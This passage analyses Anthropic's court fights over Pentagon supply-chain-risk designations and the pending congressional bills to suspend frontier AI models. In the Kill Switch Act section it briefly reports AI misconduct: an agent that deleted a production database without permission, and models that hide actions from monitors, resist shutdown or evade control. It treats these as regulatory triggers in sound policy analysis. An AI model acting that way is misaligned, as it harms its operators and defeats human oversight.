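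On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions, on the ground that it was essential to national security. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced on X that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". On 4 March Anthropic received two letters from him, each designating it a supply chain risk under a different statute.

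### Two procurement statutes

Both statutes let officials keep a risky supplier out of government systems without the usual contracting procedures. Congress passed what is now 10 U.S.C. 3252 in 2010 because it feared foreign suppliers would plant flaws in military systems. It added 41 U.S.C. 4713 in 2018 as part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
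|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Defense officials, for national security systems | The head of any executive agency, for information technology generally |
| Definition of the risk | That "an adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | That "any person" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
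| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Steps before exclusion | Consultation, a written determination, and notice to Congress | A joint recommendation from two senior officials, notice to the company with a chance to respond, a written determination, and notice to Congress |
| Limits on disclosure | The Secretary may withhold his reasons | The notice may leave out information for security reasons |
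| Judicial review | An APA suit in a trial court, unless the Secretary has withheld his reasons | A petition to the D.C. Circuit only |

Hegseth invoked an exception to the steps in section 4713 of the U.S. Code, *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*. The exception, for "an urgent national security interest", lets an agency head act first and notify the company later.

The two statutes have different rules for judicial review. If the Secretary withholds his reasons under section 3252, the exclusion cannot be challenged in a bid protest, in which companies contest contract decisions, or, on a broad reading, in any federal court. Hegseth did not rely on that protection, and the government later filed its whole record publicly, so Lin did not need to decide how far it reaches. Under section 4713, an exclusion can be challenged only by petitioning the D.C. Circuit within 60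 days, and Anthropic (2026) filed its petition on 9 March. The judges there apply tests much like those in section 706 of the APA and may look at classified evidence, as in challenges to terrorist designations.

### The California ruling

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 27 August without a trial, because the parties did not dispute the main facts. Anthropic won on every claim except one, though Lin dismissed some claims against agencies that had done little or nothing.

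For its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government argued that a contract negotiation involves no protected speech. Lin answered that Amodei had been taking part in a public debate about military AI, and that the Supreme Court had rejected a similar argument in *Vullo*. Much of the evidence of motive came from officials. Hegseth accused the company in a post of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal", and officials wrote in the memo supporting the designation that the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

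That shifted the burden to the government to prove that it would have taken the same steps if Anthropic had kept quiet. The government argued that Anthropic's refusal to accept the contract term would have been enough. Lin disagreed for two main reasons. The government's lawyers had said they feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed, so signing would not have removed the supposed risk. The Pentagon had also accepted the restrictions for two years while giving the company a Top Secret clearance and praising its work.

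The government has more freedom to react to speech by its own employees and contractors, under a balancing test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968). Lin held that the test did not apply because forbidding other companies to deal with Anthropic was an exercise of the government's power to regulate and had little to do with managing a contract. She added that Anthropic would also have won under *Pickering*.

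On due process, Lin found that the government had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work, a combination that triggers constitutional protection. She relied on an August 2026 D.C. Circuit ruling for Hesai, a company that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". As in *Ralls*, the government owed Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before it acted, unless there was an emergency. The memo assumed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and a hearing might well have mattered because undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

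The APA claims covered several actions:

- **The ban on commercial activity.** The government conceded that no statute authorised it and argued that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote. Lin treated the post as a final decision, since a contractor that ignored it risked losing Pentagon business. If lack of authority made an order unreviewable, she reasoned, nobody could ever challenge an order for exceeding an official's authority.
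- **The designation's legal basis.** Section 3252 is about covert attacks by an adversary, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly.
- **The designation's procedure.** Hegseth declared that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record discussed any. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, wrote it while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic.
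- **The designation's reasons.** Michael finished his memo one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. In court the government then dropped its claim that Anthropic could shut Claude down during an operation and relied on the risk of a corrupted update.
- **The other agencies.** A separate provision, 5 U.S.C. 558, forbids agencies to impose sanctions without legal authority. Eight agencies had broken it by cutting Anthropic off on the President's order, and the Pentagon had broken it by doing so on Hegseth's.

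Anthropic lost on one claim, that the order was ultra vires because the President had no power to make every agency stop using the company's products. Lin cited *Dalton v. Specter* for the rule that exceeding statutory authority is not in itself a constitutional violation. Anthropic had mentioned four procurement statutes only in passing and had not shown that the order clearly went beyond the President's constitutional authority. The loss had little practical effect because Lin had already found that the agencies violated the First Amendment by carrying out the order, and she could forbid them to continue without ruling against the President.

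### Deference and a four-page memo

Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security. But the government's entire rationale was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after two of the three challenged actions. By the summer the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was that officials no longer trusted it, and they had no evidence that it had tried to interfere with military systems or planned to.

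The government's own conduct also undercut its claim that Anthropic was a risk. Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security three days before he called it a risk. On 4 March, two days after describing Anthropic as "hostile", Michael emailed Amodei that a deal was "very close". By April the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model. In the TikTok case the Supreme Court deferred to a prediction that the government had supported with evidence, but the judge in this case found no reasoned prediction to defer to.

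The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, criticised Lin's ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, its lawyer Joel Thayer agrees with Lin that invoking national security cannot end judicial review, but objects that a company should not become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". That is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which the ruling allows. Lin set aside the designation and the ban on commercial activity, and said an injunction against the agencies would follow.

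### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Anthropic did worse in Washington from the start. On 8 April 2026, three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while they considered it (*Order*, 2026). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case*, they weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active conflict.

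On 25 September the same panel rejected Anthropic's challenge by two votes to one. Judge Katsas, who had also written the *Changji Esquel* opinion on export controls, wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Rao joined. Anthropic argued that "otherwise manipulate" must mean something hostile, because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), Katsas held that "manipulate" does not always imply bad intent, and that Anthropic had manipulated Claude's design and operation by training it to refuse certain tasks. The law, he wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

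Katsas also found enough evidence of danger. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that he cited tasks Claude had refused for government users and a disagreement over whether Anthropic's terms barred Claude's use in an overseas operation. He thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage".

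The majority accepted the finding that no less intrusive measure was available, and held that Hegseth could prefer a "clean break" to reviewing Claude's uses system by system. Anthropic said the designation had branded it a security threat, but Katsas thought ending its contracts for the same stated reasons would have been just as damaging. He noted that investors reportedly valued the company at over $900 billion.

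The majority held that a chance to contest the decision afterwards satisfied due process, because the Pentagon had a legitimate need to act quickly and had promptly explained its reasons. It rejected the free speech claim for lack of causation, reading the record to show that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term officials considered essential. In the majority's view, officials had never retaliated during Anthropic's years of public advocacy, and had kept seeking a deal after the company published articles calling for limits on AI.

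Judge Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" as covering only deceptive or subversive acts, as the verbs before it do, and thought Congress was concerned with threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor that refuses the Secretary's terms risks "being designated a national security threat".

The National Law Review goes further, suggesting that an agency could now designate an ordinary software company because the company can push updates or cut off a customer that does not pay. The agency would still have to find that the risk was significant and that exclusion was necessary. But if it can reject milder measures because it prefers to end the relationship entirely, those requirements may not restrain it much.

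### Rehearing and appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full D.C. Circuit. According to The Vanguard USA, the company argues that the panel turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". It also says that the panel departed from the circuit's own due process decisions and ignored direct evidence of retaliation. It objects that the majority treated procedural failings as harmless because it thought a hearing would not have changed Hegseth's mind. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports a further argument, that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

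The government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts of appeals rarely grant such requests, though Henderson's dissent gives this one a better chance than most.

In California, the government had already appealed a preliminary injunction that Lin issued in March. With both sides' agreement, the Ninth Circuit put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. For now, both decisions stand. Under section 4713, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but it may not enforce the section 3252 designation or Hegseth's ban on other dealings with Anthropic.

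### How much the wording explains

The courts disagreed over whether Anthropic was a "supply chain risk" because the two statutes define the term differently. Section 3252 requires "an adversary" and ends its list of acts with "subvert", while section 4713 covers "any person" and ends with "manipulate". Katsas drew this contrast. He accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive, but held that section 4713 did not require one.

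The rest of the disagreement comes from how closely each court checked the Pentagon's reasoning, not from the statutes' wording. Both statutes require a finding that less intrusive measures are unavailable, and the Pentagon made both findings on the same day. Judge Lin wanted evidence that officials had considered alternatives, while the D.C. Circuit accepted a plausible reason for not pursuing them. A developer challenging an AI licensing decision could face either approach.

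The First and Fifth Amendments also apply equally in both courts. On due process, the courts disagreed about urgency. Lin saw none, because the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon needed to act quickly, although it had given itself 180 days to remove Claude. Anthropic can fairly argue that this finding is hard to reconcile with *Hesai*, which the same court had decided five weeks earlier.

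The courts drew opposite conclusions about motive partly because they were judging different actions. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the section 4713 designation, whereas Lin's case included the President's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on private dealings. A dispute over a military contract might explain why the Pentagon dropped a supplier, but not why the agency that regulates housing finance had to stop using Claude or why a defence contractor could not use it for civilian customers.

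The evidence on the designation alone is more evenly balanced than either ruling suggests. Hegseth tied his threat to the contract term on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, which supports the D.C. Circuit's ruling. But the record contains no mention of a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press, and the memo itself contains a complaint about publicity. Lin saw no contradiction in officials seeking a deal while publicly punishing the company.

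### Refusing to buy and forbidding release

Neither court ruled on whether the government may stop an AI company from releasing a model. Claude stayed on sale to the public throughout. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told Lin that Pentagon contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers. The department also said that the section 3252 designation did not stop them from using Claude as a tool to write software for a military system.

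The government has wide freedom to choose its suppliers, and Anthropic did not claim a right to the contract. Its lawyer said at the May hearing that officials could choose not to buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). The company objected to the designation and to its effect on Anthropic's business with others.

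Much of the D.C. Circuit's reasoning depends on the government being the customer. Katsas worried about a weapon that would not fire, and he saw the refusal of a contract term as a reason to end the relationship. A Secretary of Commerce who refuses a licence to release a model is regulating the developer, not choosing a supplier. Her refusal would also stop the developer from supplying the model to any customer, so the developer would have a stronger claim to a prior hearing than Anthropic.

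Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" with Anthropic came closest to a licensing power, because it used the Pentagon's spending to control dealings between private companies. Just Security had argued that it went far beyond his statutory authority. By the time Lin ruled, the government had stopped defending it.

But the D.C. Circuit's method of interpretation could carry over to an AI statute. If the statute let the Secretary refuse a licence whenever a developer might "manipulate" a model's operation, a court following Katsas would not ask why the developer had trained the model as it did. Every developer shapes its model's behaviour through training, so the clause could cover almost any of them.

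### Retaliation as a limit on security decisions

A clause barring review of "any determination" would have blocked most of Lin's statutory findings, including those on the definition, the missing alternatives and the wrong official. The free speech and due process claims would probably have survived, and either would have been enough for Anthropic to win before her. She also held that judges hearing constitutional claims can look beyond the agency's official record, which let her consider Michael's email and a company official's account of the February meeting.

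Retaliation claims therefore limit even a very broad security power, but the developer has to prove a retaliatory motive. Much of Anthropic's evidence came from social media posts that the President and Hegseth made before the formal paperwork existed. If a Secretary sent a one-paragraph refusal and said nothing about the chief executive, the developer would have little evidence except the timing and whatever documents a judge allowed it to see.

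The D.C. Circuit's decision makes the task harder when the official has another dispute with the company. If the developer had also refused to remove a safety restriction or share its model with the government, the Secretary could say that refusal was her real reason, and judges following Katsas might believe her.

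## The bills before Congress: who could halt a model, and who could review it

Courts could examine the Pentagon's case against Anthropic because Congress had left a route to court under both procurement statutes, through the APA for one and a petition to the D.C. Circuit for the other. Congress now has to decide what court review to provide for frontier models. On 23 July 2026, House members introduced two bills, each of which would let a cabinet secretary order a developer to suspend a model. Both would let the developer go to court, but one would make it wait up to 45 days first.

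### Five proposals

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give the Homeland Security Secretary a similar power once something has gone wrong.

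Two other bills would require government testing before release. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would send models to the National Security Agency (NSA) first, according to MeriTalk. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025, would send them to the Energy Department, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

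Anthropic has also shown lawmakers its own draft bill, Reuters reported on 16 October, citing Politico. Under the draft, only a federal judge could order a suspension.

In the table, "none reported" marks points that press accounts of a proposal do not cover.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | American AI Security Act | AI Risk Evaluation Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting Commerce and the intelligence director | NSA, under Commerce Department rules | Energy Department | A federal trial judge, at Commerce's request |
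| Trigger | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | A "covered incident" has occurred | First release or substantial modification of a covered model | Release of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or over 50 deaths or serious injuries |
| Standard of proof | Preliminary determination at first; "adequate evidence" at a hearing | None stated | None reported | None reported | None reported |
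| Notice | Before the order, unless the danger is too urgent | None before the order | Developer submits the model for review | Developer submits the model for testing | None reported; court rules normally require it |
| Duration | 45 days, then renewable 90-day orders | No limit | Up to 60 days of review, then until the developer follows NSA recommendations | Until the developer complies; programme ends after seven years | None reported |
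| Penalties | Up to $10 million a day; up to ten years in prison | Up to $20 million a day | None reported | At least $1 million a day | None reported |
| Court | Federal trial court in Washington, then D.C. Circuit | D.C. Circuit | None reported | None reported | Federal trial court in Washington |
| Standard of review | Arbitrary and capricious, for final orders | None stated; the APA's would apply | The APA's, unless the bill provides otherwise | The APA's, unless the bill provides otherwise | The judge makes the first decision |

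### The FRONTIER Act's first 45 days

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed limits. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It also lists the kinds of incident that count, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without human oversight. These limits would easily satisfy the intelligible principle test. A frontier model must also be designed for "generality of output", so the developer of a protein-design system would have a good argument that the bill did not cover that system.

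Anthropic's defence in June was that other companies' public models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. The bill's exclusion for information that people can already get elsewhere would not have supported that defence, because it applies only to information from "a source other than a foundation model". Anthropic would have had to rely on another clause, which covers only help with weapons that is "not publicly available".

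The Secretary could start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. She would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless she explained in writing why the danger was too urgent to wait. The developer would then have ten days to request a hearing, and she would have 30 days to hold it and decide. She would have to hand over everything she had relied on and show "adequate evidence" for the order. The bill does not define that phrase, but in federal contracting rules it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a lower standard than "more likely than not".

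A provisional order would last at most 45 days. To keep the model offline longer, the Secretary would need to issue a final order with written findings. That order would last 90 days, and she could renew it only on new findings.

No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) mentions judicial review but omits this delay. If the Secretary withdrew a provisional order or let it expire, no court could ever decide whether it had been lawful. Had Howard Lutnick used this power against Anthropic on 12 June, the order could have lasted until 27 July without judicial review. He lifted the real order on 30 June. *Touby* left a similar gap in the emergency drug law, where it could last 18 months. The bill forbids a second provisional order on substantially the same facts, but a developer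 could not enforce that rule in court until the Secretary issued a final order.

The bill would let courts hear some constitutional claims at any time. These are claims that the emergency-order section, or the Secretary's "structure or authority" under the bill, is unconstitutional. The retaliation complaint is different, because the developer would be claiming that the Secretary had misused a valid power. Government lawyers could argue that by allowing some constitutional claims, Congress had barred the others for 45 days. The developer would answer that *Webster* requires Congress to bar constitutional claims more clearly. Congress could settle the question by adding a few words to the bill.

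Once the Secretary issued a final order, the developer could challenge it in the federal trial court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within ten days. The judge would apply the APA's usual standard of review, so the complaint about ignored test results could go ahead. As in *Yakus*, a developer could not wait until the government enforced the order to contest its validity.

The bill would also bar officials, including the President, from using any other law to restrict a model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers could sue to enforce this ban. The bill might not have stopped the June export order, because Lutnick relied on a regulation about foreign military intelligence and could have argued that he had a different ground for the order.

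### An off switch for incidents that have already happened

The Kill Switch Act's trigger is broader than the FRONTIER Act's in some ways and narrower in others. A "covered incident" can be unintended conduct by a model that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. It can also be a model concealing its actions from a monitoring system, resisting a shutdown, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, even if no harm results.

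Lieu's opinion article *AI is already too powerful* (2026) describes an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April and then admitted that it should have asked first. The Secretary could call that an unintended goal and order a shutdown. But the order would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, and a judge could enforce that requirement.

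But she could act only after an incident. Lieu writes that the bill covers a model that "poses a catastrophic risk", and he cites the June order as evidence that the government needs the power. The flaw that officials feared in June was a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It was found before anyone was known to have done serious damage with it, so it probably would not have been a covered incident. The July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, might not qualify either. The bill excludes structured testing and covers systems offered to others, and Broadband Breakfast points out that the break-in began during an OpenAI test and involved an unreleased model.

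The bill also has a gap for new models, because it covers a company only if the company earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Read literally, that would exempt a model released this year, however powerful. The Secretary could change the definition by rule.

A developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would be denied. The order would stay in force throughout and have no expiry date. But the developer could go straight to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order, without waiting for a final order.

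The bill names that court but doesn't give it a standard of review. Section 706 of the APA would supply one, so judges could set aside an order that was arbitrary or based on a misreading of "covered incident". Section 705 would let them postpone the order while they decided. If the Secretary had ignored the developer's request for reconsideration, she could defend the order only with the reasons she recorded when she issued it.

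### Review before release

The American AI Security Act would come closest to a licence. Developers would give the NSA access to a model and information about its training and safety tests, and the agency would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The review would last 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release, but could release the model if the government missed the deadline. Official delay would therefore help the developer, whereas under the Kill Switch Act it would help the government.

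Courts would probably reject a government argument that a recommendation is not a decision they can review, although that argument succeeded in the shipyard case. In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court reviewed a wildlife agency's opinion that was advisory in theory but had legal consequences in practice. A recommendation that a developer must follow before selling its product looks much the same.

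Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would bar a developer from releasing a covered model unless it took part in the Energy Department's testing and supplied whatever code, training data and model weights officials requested. According to Biometric Update, the developer would have to comply with the programme but would not need to reach a particular score. The department's power would lie mostly in deciding what to demand and when a developer had complied. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of covered systems, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

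MeriTalk's and Biometric Update's accounts of the bills do not mention judicial review. If the bills have no judicial review clause, the APA would let a developer sue in federal district court and raise all four of the hypothetical developer's complaints. The government could still argue that some choices, such as which tests to run, are committed to agency discretion. The APA also sets no deadline for the court to rule, which would matter more to a developer kept off the market than the exact wording of the standard of review.

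### Asking a judge first

Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a judge before a model went offline, whereas agencies usually act first and courts review the action afterward. No other agency could halt a model. According to Business Today, the draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reporting. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the draft reflects the company's published policy framework and would give the government the "ability to block or deter dangerous deployments".

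Anthropic has an obvious interest here, because it lost two models to an order that no judge reviewed. Its draft also covers fewer dangers than the FRONTIER Act. It reportedly covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade control, but not chemical or nuclear weapons.

Lieu defends his bill by pointing out that the Consumer Product Safety Commission already pulls hazardous toys from shops. Under the law, the commission is to file a case in federal court when it thinks a product is imminently hazardous. Judges can act quickly, since ordinary court rules let them issue a temporary restraining order without notice in an emergency, initially for up to 14 days. If a court treated the release of a model as speech, requiring the agency to go to a judge first would also answer much of the free speech objection.

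The main objection is that the government would need evidence ready for a judge when it knew least. If officials had only a warning from a trusted company, as in June, a judge might refuse. Whether that was a good result would depend on whether the warning was right.

### The case for wide discretion

Nobody cited here asks Congress to bar all court review. The argument is about how much discretion officials need, and its strongest part is the need to act quickly. Lieu writes that "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls Lieu's bill a step towards keeping people in control, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports that the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI,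 which campaign on the dangers of advanced AI, also support it.

The need to act quickly is a good reason to let the Secretary act before a hearing. It is a much weaker reason to bar judicial review afterwards, because a suspended model can do little more harm while a court considers the case. The exception is a model whose weights are already public, because no order can recall them.

Secrecy is harder to deal with. The White House has declined to publish its voluntary testing framework, and Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the security clearances to replace government reviewers. Judges can read classified evidence in private, but the developer can't answer evidence it hasn't seen. The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to give the developer "all information" she relied on, with no exception for intelligence. To keep intelligence secret, she might leave her best evidence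 out of the case or ask Congress to rewrite the clause.

Under the APA, judges would not have to evaluate a model, which the argument from technical judgment says they cannot do. They would ask only whether the Secretary had considered the evidence and explained her decision. Deference to an agency's expertise also assumes that the agency has experts. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre has roughly 30 staff and has had about $30 million in total since 2024. Rasser, a vice president at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, puts that at about a tenth of what its British counterpart spends.

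### The case for checks

Critics on the left and right worry about favouritism in the current system. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress imagines a president holding back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which his family has invested. Voters and congressional committees can punish such corruption only if they find out about it, and the June letter became public through a leak.

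Londoño argues that the risk of retaliation is unusually high for AI because AI produces expressive content. Conner fears that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's output as a condition of release. The government's best answer is that courts could still hear constitutional claims, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling on Anthropic makes that less reassuring. Requiring officials to give written reasons when they issue an order would help, because a judge could compare those reasons with what officials said later.

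Officials can also simply make mistakes. Rasser blames the June shutdown on a system in which a competitor's private report reached a cabinet secretary and nobody independent checked it. He adds that sudden shutdowns push customers towards Chinese models. The usual reply is that a wrongful release is worse than a wrongful suspension, because it might kill people, while a suspension costs money. This justifies acting on thin evidence for a few days, but after a month the government should be able to show a judge stronger evidence.

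Some critics expect any new agency to end up serving the industry it regulates. Rasser answers that the present system already serves the industry, because the outcome depends on which chief executive can reach which secretary. He would give the agency's leaders fixed, staggered terms and fund it with public money instead of industry fees.

### Between full review and none

Most of the compromises begin with orders that expire. Rasser proposes a 72-hour emergency review, a temporary order, and a written decision within 30 days, with the order lapsing if officials miss a deadline. He argues that 72 hours would be enough because the agency would only be checking one specific claim against tests it had already run. He also wants milder remedies, such as a required patch or restricted access, so that officials have options between doing nothing and a complete shutdown. The FRONTIER Act would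 also allow partial restrictions.

Short orders can end before a court rules. Congress could fix that by letting a developer claim limited compensation for an unlawful suspension. A claim for money would let the case continue after the order ended. The customer that sued over the June order had no such option under the APA.

Courts could protect secret evidence by holding closed hearings. The supply-chain statute already lets the D.C. Circuit read classified evidence, and Congress could add lawyers with security clearances to argue the developer's side. Lawyers for Guantánamo detainees have worked this way, seeing evidence that their clients could not. A cleared lawyer who cannot discuss the evidence with the developer's engineers is at a disadvantage, particularly in a dispute about how a model behaves, but having such a lawyer is better than having nobody to question the evidence.

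Conner suggests that Congress might also be able to override a restriction. Under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), both chambers would have to pass the measure and send it to the President, who could veto it to protect his own Secretary. It would be more effective to make orders expire unless Congress extended them, as emergency import surcharges do after 150 days. Even then, a developer could not count on Congress to check each order, because Congress is slow and might want to avoid the vote.

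### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 House seats to 173 and a 56–44 majority in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then expires and would have to be reintroduced.

- **AI Kill Switch Act.** It is in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants a vote before January, and House Democrats have since elected him chair of their caucus, which will give him more influence over the next agenda.
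- **FRONTIER Act.** It went to the Energy and Commerce and the Science committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan is rewriting it so that stricter state laws survive, and Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. The reported revisions do not affect the emergency orders.
- **American AI Security Act.** It is before the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees.
- **Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.** It has not become law, and the Senate would have to take it up again next year.
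- **Anthropic's draft.** Reuters named no sponsor for it in October.

The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for frontier safety legislation but calls its scope and timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Some Democrats want Congress itself to decide on restrictions. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed banning the release of superintelligent AI and pausing advanced development until a new federal agency exists.

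Any of these bills would need Republican votes. Democrats will be four short of the 60 senators normally needed to end debate, and further from the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto. In September, President Trump dismissed industry leaders' calls for a slowdown, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* A law passed in 2027 would also give the power to his own cabinet until January 2029, which gives Democrats a strong reason to insist on judicial review.
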